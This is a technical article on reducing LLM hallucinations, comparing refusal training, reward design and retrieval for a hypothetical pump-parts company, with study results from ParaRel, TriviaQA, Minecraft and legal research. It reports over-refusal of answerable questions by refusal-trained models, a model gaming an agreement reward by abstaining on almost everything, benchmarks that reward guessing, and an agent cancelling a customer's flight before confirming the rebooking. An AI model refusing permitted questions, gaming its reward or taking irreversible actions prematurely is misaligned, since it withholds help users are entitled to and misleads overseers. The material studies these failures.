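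Penalizing the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself could in principle preserve refusals, if the copy still refuses. But in Kaplan and colleagues' procedure, the copy has already been trained for one pass on questions that all have answers. Before relying on the penalty, the company could ask the base model, the frozen copy and the final model about a few hundred made-up pump numbers and count how often each one gives a torque.

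## Training the model to say it does not know

Abstention training adds refusals to the training data so that the pump model can say it does not know, instead of inventing a torque, when asked about a pump that appears in no document. The company has to pair the refusals with the right questions and decide how many to include.

### Turning wrong answers into refusals

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work starts from. In the simplest version, the company asks the base model every question in the training set and compares its answers with the staff's. The company keeps the staff's answer as the target where the model was right and replaces it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong. It then fine-tunes the model on this mixture with the ordinary SFT loss.

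Zhang and colleagues' main version keeps every correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model got the question right. This wastes no answers, and the company can set a cut-off later using the probability of "sure". They also tested the simpler replacement version, with 16 wordings of the refusal. The table shows what it did to LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, as shares of all questions recalculated from their accuracy and answer rates:

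| Training and test questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, familiar kinds of question | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| With refusals, familiar kinds of question | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary SFT, new kinds of question | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| With refusals, new kinds of question | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% |

Refusal training removed most of the wrong answers, but on familiar kinds of question it also cut the share answered correctly by 26 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the questions the model answered, which rose to 86%. That figure does not count the questions the model could have answered correctly but refused.

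They also asked about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. LLaMA-7B refused 99.5% of these questions after refusal training, compared with 20.6% after ordinary SFT. A company would want the same refusal when a customer asks about a pump it never made. However, the test contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. After the same kind of training on MMLU, LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of new MMLU questions.

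### Labels that go out of date

Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B correctly answered 37.8% of ParaRel questions of familiar kinds. Ordinary SFT raised this to 63.7%, but the refusal-trained model stayed at 37.9%. Its refusal labels came from the model before training, so they probably taught it to refuse many questions it could have learned to answer.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured how quickly such labels go out of date. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it already answered best, which added no new facts, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, where the score is the probability of the correct letter, scores rose on 69% of the questions that started below 0.5, though this counts even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of ten sampled answers that are right,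 scores rose on only 12 to 23% of the low-scoring questions. Outdated labels are therefore a real problem, but the MMLU figure overstates it for free-text answers.

CRaFT uses this trial run to clean the data. It drops low-scoring questions whose scores improved and attaches refusals only to those whose scores got worse. From what remains, it keeps the known questions the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones the model answers least consistently.

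The problem is worse for the pump company, because it wants to teach the model new facts. If its training target for the P-40 were "35 Nm. I am unsure", the model could learn the torque and the doubt together. It would be more sensible to teach the torques first, then question the fine-tuned model, and then build the refusal data. The company could build that data from pump numbers it has never sold, because refusing to answer questions about them stays correct however much the model learns.

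### Facts the model half knows

Facts that the base model gets right only some of the time cause both over-refusal and missed errors. Suppose the model gets each of 100 engineering facts right half the time, and the company asks about each one once. By chance, about 50 will count as known and 50 as unknown. If nothing else separates the two groups, the trained model will refuse about half of the questions. It would have answered about 25 of the refused questions correctly, and it will get about 25 of the others wrong.

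An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, looked for such questions inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vector x for a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe separates the predicted right and wrong answers with a flat boundary, and the distance of a question from it is

$$d(x) = \frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

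where w and b are the numbers the probe learns. Near the boundary, the known and unknown questions overlapped heavily. An and colleagues kept only the 25% of questions farthest from it, then trained the model to answer those on the known side and refuse those on the unknown side.

They measured reliability out of 100 as the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering questions the model originally got right and one for refusing those it got wrong. Adding the filter to the probe's labels raised reliability on TriviaQA from 75.7 to 77.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 73.3 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. Labelling by correctness alone gave 74.4 and 75.0. The filter helps, but most of the difficulty remains because customers will still ask the borderline questions it removes from training.

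Removing these questions would also discard many maybe-known facts, and Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on such facts. The company could keep them with their correct answers, but the model would then answer more often when it is only half sure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How sure is sure enough

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction of t/(1−t) for an error, can also put a number on this choice. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

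$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t.

If a chatbot helps customers choose among products, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the penalty is 1 point and t is 0.5. A drug-dose assistant might need t = 0.95, which means that one wrong dose cancels out 19 right ones. If both models are 80% sure of an answer, the chatbot should give it because it gains 0.6 points on average, but the dose assistant should refuse because answering would lose 3 points on average.

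A company can also work backwards. If an error costs c times what a right answer is worth, the threshold is c/(1+c). Refusals may have a cost too, because someone on the staff has to handle the question. If each refusal costs a, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

With c = 9 for a bolt torque and a = 0.5 for a call to support, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

Zhu and colleagues' TriviaQA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much the choice matters. The last two columns apply the penalties of 1 and 19 to their figures, per 100 questions:

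| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 33.6 | −564.0 |
| Original, with a prompt that allows refusals | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 33.1 | −341.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 | −668.9 |
| SFT with refusals for wrong answers | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 32.2 | −205.4 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 32.6 | −163.6 |
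| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0.5, refusal training is no better than the original model, because it removes about as many right answers as wrong ones. It still does better than ordinary SFT, which is the fairer comparison for a company that has to fine-tune anyway. At t = 0.95, both refusal methods are far better than the original model, but a model that refused everything would beat them. CRaFT was right in only 80% of the answers it gave. TriviaQA does not test knowledge of drug doses, but the table shows that no single amount of abstention suits both uses.

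It also shows that CRaFT didn't reduce over-refusal in the ordinary sense, although Zhu and colleagues designed it to. With CRaFT, the model gave slightly fewer right answers than with the simpler method, and somewhat fewer wrong ones. They prefer CRaFT because it scores higher on their own metric, which deducts about two points per error on this test, equivalent to t = 0.67.

The training data contained four refusals for every answer, which must have pushed the model towards refusing. A company could start with fewer refusals per answer and adjust the ratio until the score at its own threshold stops improving.

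### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most popular benchmarks in effect set t to zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than a refusal. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses the rest. Model B gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets four right. B wins by 64 to 60 on accuracy despite giving 36 false answers, so developers who choose between models by accuracy will keep choosing B. With a penalty of 1 point per error, A would win by 60 to 28.

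Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests won't change this while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They would add thresholds to established tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. Stating the threshold in the instructions matters because a model that can adjust to it could do well under any penalty. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model may win under one penalty and lose under another.

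They use grading to explain only why hallucinations survive later training. They trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, using a proof that relates generating text to judging whether it is valid. If a model can't tell valid statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones, at a rate roughly at least twice its error rate in telling them apart. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its output would then match its training text poorly. Frequent refusals therefore have to come from later training.

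Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the work with Kalai and colleagues, described it in a talk as entirely theoretical. It shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Better grading also can't give a model knowledge of its own limits. In tests by Pan and colleagues, more cautious prompts produced many more refusals, but most models got little better at choosing which questions to refuse. A stated confidence threshold could have the same result.

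### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can build the costs into training. Kang and colleagues had already shown that a model learns to guess or abstain depending on the reward for each. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, applied this to questions with something wrong in them, such as a maths problem that omits a necessary value. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems of which about 30% were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

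| Type of question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | None exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct account of what is missing |

The larger reward for explaining what is missing makes refusals more useful. For example, a model fine-tuned on pump data might reply that choosing a seal kit requires the serial number, instead of only "I don't know".

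Liang and colleagues tested several versions on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions:

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original, with five worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
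| Trained with no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The version trained without unanswerable questions is good evidence for the argument about grading. It had the best accuracy by just over ten points, so an ordinary leaderboard would put it first, yet it refused only 4.4% of the questions that had no answer. When the penalty for needless refusals was removed instead, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

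Much of the improvement over the original model didn't require training, since five examples in the prompt raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. Abstain-R1 also improved less on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, where these refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%.

The reward table would encourage the pump company's model to guess when it hasn't learned a fact. The P-55 has a bolt torque, so a question about it counts as answerable even if the model has never learned the value. A guess earns 0 or 1 and "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing always scores higher. Abstain-R1 learns to detect when a question is missing information. To train a model to refuse when it lacks a fact, the company would have to penalise wrong answers more than refusals.

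### Carrying refusals over to another subject

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) tried to reward a model for recognising its own uncertainty. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" answer earns a reward if at least half the answers agree with it, and an "unsure" answer earns one if fewer than half do.

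When An and Xu rewarded only agreement, the model learned to exploit the reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure", which amounted to abstaining on almost everything. Adding a reward for correct answers fixed this. The method can still reward a model for being sure of a mistake it makes consistently, and many of the confident errors in Huang, Li and colleagues' chat models were consistent mistakes.

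An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel and then tested it on general trivia and science exam questions, using the same reliability measure out of 100:

| Training on ParaRel | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| SFT, labels from disagreement between answers | 76.6 | 47.7 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, same training data as the row above | 73.9 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
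| An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the subject used for training but much worse on others. On the science questions, the share of right answers fell from 65.3% before training to 14.6% with R-Tuning, mainly because the model refused too often. With An and Xu's reward, it fell only to 52.4%. The methods in the two middle rows used the same data, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from using reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

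The choice of training questions may matter just as much. An and colleagues trained the same Llama model with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, which covers many more subjects than ParaRel, and it scored 63.5 on these science questions. That is slightly higher than the score An and Xu's reward achieved after training on ParaRel, though the studies graded answers differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a company that trains its model to refuse using only pump questions should expect problems when customers ask about anything else. Mixing in general questions would be a simple precaution. All these tests used short factual questions, so they don't show whether refusal training would help with other kinds of error.

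### Questions from later Minecraft updates

It is hard to test whether a model can identify questions it lacks the information to answer, because researchers rarely know what was in its training data. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, addressed this problem using Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding new items. They collected the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025 and let models search only that version. They wrote 300 questions about features that first appeared in pages created later, and 700 about features in the old version. To check for leaks, they also asked the models the 300 questions without any documents and looked for correct answers.

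One question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the wiki, made up a value of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not an item in the game. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model had no way to determine whether the item existed. A pump company's language model would make the same mistake if it told a customer, without evidence, that the company doesn't sell a P-55.

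They tested 27 models, 13 of them with step-by-step "thinking" both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. The table gives the averages with and without retrieval, in which a search finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt:

| Access to the old wiki | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
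| Up to two further searches if the model asks | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. The passages may help by showing the model where the answer ought to be, as the list of four armours does. But further searches significantly lowered abstention in 30 configurations and hardly improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a Sulfur Cube after the first search, but then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. A pump model could make the same mistake if it searched for the P-55 until it found a page about the P-50.

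Rewriting the query and re-ranking the results, which are also common ways to improve search, lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested. Removing the background story attached to each question raised correct abstention in all 10 models tested, because the story had often led the search to familiar but irrelevant pages.

The benchmark covers a single game, and language models wrote and graded most of it. The grader's labels did match the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. The prompt also didn't warn models that the game might contain newer items. The pump company could add such a warning about its own products, but Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether it helps.

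### Larger models and longer reasoning

In Thakur and colleagues' tests, newer or larger models were not significantly better at abstaining, although larger ones answered more accurately. Without retrieval, turning on thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models, by an average of 14 points, and significantly raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so the result changes if those count as abstentions. With retrieval, the effect of thinking varied by model.

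Liang and colleagues' results point the same way. DeepSeek-R1, built by training the V3 base model to reason, refused fewer unanswerable questions than the chat version of V3 on all three of their benchmarks. The rates were 52.2% against 58.4%, 9.1% against 31.2%, and 63.8% against 72.1%. Most of the questions behind the first pair of figures came from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AbstentionBench showed that even frontier reasoning models struggle with unanswerable questions. One would expect reasoning models to refuse less often if their training rewards correct answers and rarely includes questions without one.

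When a model can take actions, abstaining too late can be worse than giving a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, where the model should carry out one task and decline the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some models cancelled a customer's flight before checking whether they could book the replacement, then explained that they couldn't book it. If the pump model can place orders, the company would have to check that the model refuses before the wrong seal kit ships.

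### What abstention training costs in use

Thakur and colleagues also took three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain and compared each with the model it was built from. The largest reported gain was for Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With one search, it correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones and refused the rest. The search had missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so some of those refusals were reasonable, but most were over-refusals.

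Abstain-R1 was another of the three models. Liang and colleagues report that it keeps its ability to answer, and on their own test it refused only slightly more answerable questions than the original model. In the Minecraft test, it abstained more but attempted fewer answerable questions and answered less accurately overall. Its different prompt format may explain part of this. All three models ended up close to the best balance between answering and abstaining that ordinary models had reached, so a company might get a similar balance by choosing a different model.

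Suppose the pump company receives 1,000 questions, 100 of which can't be answered from its documents. At Trust-Align 3B's rates, the model would correctly refuse 89 of those 100, but it would also refuse 508 of the 900 answerable ones. Only about one in seven refusals would be correct, and the staff would still have to handle about 60% of the questions themselves.

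## Supplying the facts when the question is asked

A common rule of thumb is to fine-tune a model for form and use retrieval for facts. The pump company would train the model on its staff's tone and procedures, and use search to find the P-40 torque in a manual whenever a customer asks for it. Becker and colleagues give the main reason, which is that a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and SFT datasets are comparatively small. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for a company's questions about documents that the model's vendor did not train on.

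The rule works well for facts such as torque values, but less well for questions that need reasoning. Form and facts are hard to separate because SFT also changes how a model uses the documents it receives.

### How retrieval works

The company first splits its manuals into passages. An embedding model turns each passage b into a vector E(b), and the company stores these vectors in an index. When a customer asks a question q, the system computes E(q) and gives every passage a score:

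$$\text{score}(b, q) = E(b)\cdot E(q)$$

The system takes the K passages with the highest scores, puts them in the prompt ahead of the question, and has the language model write the reply. Many systems add a step in which a second model reads the best candidates alongside the question and keeps only a few. If the company changes a torque value, it replaces the page in the index and doesn't have to retrain anything.

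Vector search looks for passages with similar content, so it can have trouble distinguishing product codes. If a customer asks about the P-40's casing bolts, a page about the P-55's may score almost as high as the correct one. Keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, is better suited to codes such as E17. The company could combine the two scores and, when the customer names a model, exclude pages about other pumps.

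### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, ran an early direct comparison. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, which the models' training data didn't cover. They then either let the models search Wikipedia articles about the events or trained the models further on the text of those articles, with ten paraphrases of each passage:

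| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval easily outperformed fine-tuning, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval made all three models worse. However, the test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage. Also, the fine-tuning was continued pretraining on raw text rather than supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

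Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, included SFT and found a different ranking of the methods. Their questions were about events in 2024 and required combining several facts. Three 7B models scored 28–33% without help, 32–39% after continued pretraining, 65–75% with retrieval and 81–88% after SFT.

That result doesn't overturn the rule, because the SFT models had several advantages. They trained on questions that DeepSeek-R1 had written about the same passages as the test questions, and they had an added layer for choosing among the options. The models with retrieval had only three worked examples. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 54 points on the 2024 events and by 45 points on physics questions, which didn't depend on recent news, so much of the gain probably came from practice with the question type. Yang and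 colleagues did not test SFT and retrieval together.

SFT can still teach facts if the company writes enough questions about every passage. In the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, however, SFT was less accurate than putting the correct article in the prompt.

The clearest result against retrieval comes from medicine. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemma scored 46.4% without retrieval and 47.3% with it, while MedGemma scored 53.3% without it and 51.4% with it. MedGemma's lead over Gemma was statistically significant, but retrieval did not significantly change either model's score.

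Buskila suggests several reasons. The exam questions mostly ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, which no passage states outright. The searchable text came from explanations written for a different exam, and a 4B model may struggle to use three extra passages while working out an answer. A question about the P-40 torque is more like Ovadia's, since one page contains the answer, while working out why a pump has become noisy is more like Buskila's.

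### Error rates in legal research

The best measurements of what goes wrong in practice come from law. Including the text of the law in the prompt does help, and it lowered every model's rate of false statements about laws and precedents in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026).

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial research tools whose vendors had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. They registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no citation for its main claims.

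| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinations | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinations* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

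Some hallucinations had more than one cause. Without incomplete answers, the hallucination rates become roughly 21%, 44% and 46%, so when Ask Practical Law AI gave a full answer, it hallucinated about as often as Westlaw's tool. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it answered without documents. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't offer these rates as estimates for everyday use.

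The rates are also from spring 2024, and both companies released new assistants in 2025 (LLRX, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*). Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal tools on 200 questions. Their accuracy was 78–81%, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and less for lawyers working without AI. But the market leaders were absent (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*), and Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, which may have raised the average.

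In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems by combining two search methods with four language models, then asked them about European data protection law and a national civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% of those on the civil code. The worst systems, which used Llama-3.1-8B, reached 48.3% and 45.8%. Most faulty answers contained only one bad claim.

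The 8.3% error rate is probably too low. A stricter measure, which should count only the contradicted claims among those errors, gives 16.6% for the same system on the same questions. That rate should be no higher than 8.3%, so the two measures probably compare the answers with different texts. The best system also changed with the questions. On 142 new questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search had error rates of 22.5% and 33.8%, while GPT-4 with vector search had 4.2% and 8.5%.

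Court records show that the problem persists, though they can't be used to calculate an error rate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support.

### Missing, outdated and vague passages

When the right passage is missing, a model may use a similar one instead. Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five summaries described that case's ruling, or answer "none". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none". Six generative models picked a summary in 38–86% of those items.

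Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong summary in 30% of the altered items, but it answered "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right one. The generative models wrongly answered "none" in fewer than 8% of those items. For the pump company, a more cautious model would mistakenly give a torque from the P-50's page less often, but it would cause more needless calls to support.

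An outdated passage is harder to notice because the citation is real. Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source supports a claim only for the right jurisdiction, date and status. Pump manuals have the same problem, since one seal kit fits units built before the design change and another fits those built after it. The company should store each page's revision date and range of serial numbers, and use them to filter the search.

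A passage can also be on topic without containing the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, gave Llama 3 8B web search results and a prompt that allowed it to answer "I don't know". In four tests of 100 questions each, right answers rose by 9 to 12 percentage points and wrong answers by 9 to 14. The researchers suspected that many of the retrieved sentences were relevant but too general to answer from. Supplying whole web pages to a model with a much longer context window didn't help. But Thakur and colleagues found that one search usually made newer models better at abstaining, so a company has to measure the effect of search on its own model.

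Questions that contain a false premise can also cause errors. Das and colleagues asked how data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many of the systems described one. Among the expert's data protection questions, all six systems tested had their highest error rates on those with false premises. Magesh and colleagues instead found commercial tools most accurate on such questions, but they also gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

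### Answers that contradict the passage

Sometimes the search finds the right documents and the answer is still wrong. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, even though all three articles it cited discussed the reversal, one of them in its title. This was probably because the model had learned the older rule from far more text than the new one. Magesh and colleagues raise this possibility for legal tools in general, but they couldn't see exactly which parts of a document the model received.

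The pump model could make the same error after SFT on the old replies. If the company revises the P-40 torque from 35 to 40 Nm and updates the manual, the prompt will contain 40, but the model may still answer 35 because it learned that value in training. Before relying on retrieval, the company could put altered torques in test passages and count how often the model gives a different value.

Other contradictions look like misreading. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in an online game, but the cited passage only described what the defendant had announced. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) similarly described tools that cite real cases but misreport their contents. A customer may be less likely to check a torque value that has a page number next to it.

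### How fine-tuning changes the use of documents

In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied ClimateGPT, a 7B model trained on climate texts. When they gave it retrieved passages, those passages supported only 30% of the claims in its answers, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, which comes from the same pretrained model.

They found a likely cause in the fine-tuning data. Annotators had written answers and listed their sources. An automatic rule then picked a short passage from those sources to go with each answer. For open-ended questions, the passages supported only 43% of what the answers claimed, so the model was learning to add things its passages didn't contain. This is the imitation problem again, because the annotators had read the whole source and the model was given only the passage.

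Thulke and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with parts of the climate data removed:

| Climate examples used in SFT, besides general data | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| All except those with attached passages | 57% |
| Open-ended questions only | 49% |
| Tasks on a text in the prompt only | 58% |
| None | 53% |

Removing the examples with attached passages nearly doubled the share of supported claims. Tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt seem to have helped, probably because the answers stayed close to the text. On a separate set of climate policy questions, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%.

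GPT-4o judged the claims, and Thulke and colleagues did not systematically check its verdicts against human judgments. The removed examples also included about 1,000 faithful ones, and many contained distractors, irrelevant passages meant to teach the model to ignore bad search results. The experiment therefore can't show whether distractors help.

The pump company could easily create the same fault. Suppose it searches its manuals for passages to attach to each of the 10,000 replies, but one reply gives a torque of 35 Nm that the engineer took from a drawing missing from the search index. Training on that reply and its passages teaches the model to state torques its passages don't contain. The company should check every claim in a reply against the attached passages and either add the missing source or delete the claim. Thulke and colleagues likewise suggest looking for supporting passages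 before discarding an example.

Training a model without documents may also weaken its use of them. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on recent events, fine-tuned models gained less from retrieval than their base models did. On established subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, with retrieval in both cases, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the base model in 17 of 30 comparisons and higher in eight, mostly by small margins. The effect is plausible, but the models tested were small and date from 2023.

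Fine-tuning can also improve how a model uses documents when the training examples teach that skill. In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B received seven passages with each of 500 questions that required combining facts. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 32% to 44%, so more than half its answers were still wrong. A company can also fine-tune the embedding model that retrieves the documents. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that answers improved about equally whether the two models were trained separately, together or in two phases, so a company can reasonably choose the cheapest option that suits it.

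It also helps if the model can ask the customer for missing details, such as a serial number. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) fine-tuned the small model Granite-4.0-micro to write clarifying questions, which raised its F1 score from 56.8% to 89.7%. Larger models given only a prompt tended to ask for clarification too often.

### Where retrieval falls short

Retrieval can't supply what nobody has written down. An experienced engineer may recognise a failing bearing from a customer's description of the noise, though no manual explains how. The staff's replies contain many examples of such judgements, so SFT might teach the model some of this skill. The usual risk is that the model copies the engineer's confidence without having the experience that justifies it.

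Questions whose answers are spread across many documents are also difficult, because a search returns only a few passages. In Vals AI's test, scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. Lawyers did better than the tools where an answer depended on context and judgement. In *CRMA* (2026), a small pilot on personal notes, a fine-tuned 1.1B model beat a retrieval system built on the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash on all ten questions that required inference from one collection. Ten questions are far too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to test such questions separately from simple lookups.

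Speed and privacy can favour fine-tuning as well. Each retrieved passage lengthens the prompt, and the search takes time. A company that can't send documents to an outside provider may prefer a small local model. But Buskila ran the retrieval system locally too, so privacy alone doesn't rule retrieval out. Fine-tuning, however, makes access harder to control. The company can keep a confidential price list out of a customer's search results, but it can't reliably stop a model that has memorised the prices from stating them.

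## Why no single method covers every error

Every remedy so far leaves some errors in place. Retrieval can supply the P-40 torque but not an engineer's judgement about a noisy bearing. Refusal training prevents some invented answers but also makes the model refuse questions it could answer. One reason is that wrong answers that look the same to a customer can arise in different ways inside the model. The other is that a company wants things from its model that conflict with each other. Neither reason proves that a general fix is impossible, and some recent results suggest that parts of one already exist.

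### Wrong answers with and without an association

A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong, but the answer has some basis, because Obama lived in Chicago for years and the two names often appear together in text. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of someone obscure may have no basis for the answer except that Portland is a city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use cases like these to illustrate two kinds of error, which they call associated and unassociated hallucinations.

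Their experiments covered parents, spouses and birth dates. They put 12,293 such questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both only pretrained. When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information at the position of the person's name, and attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last position, where the answer begins. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name and measured how far the output probabilities moved. With P for the original distribution and Q for the one after blocking, their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

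$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

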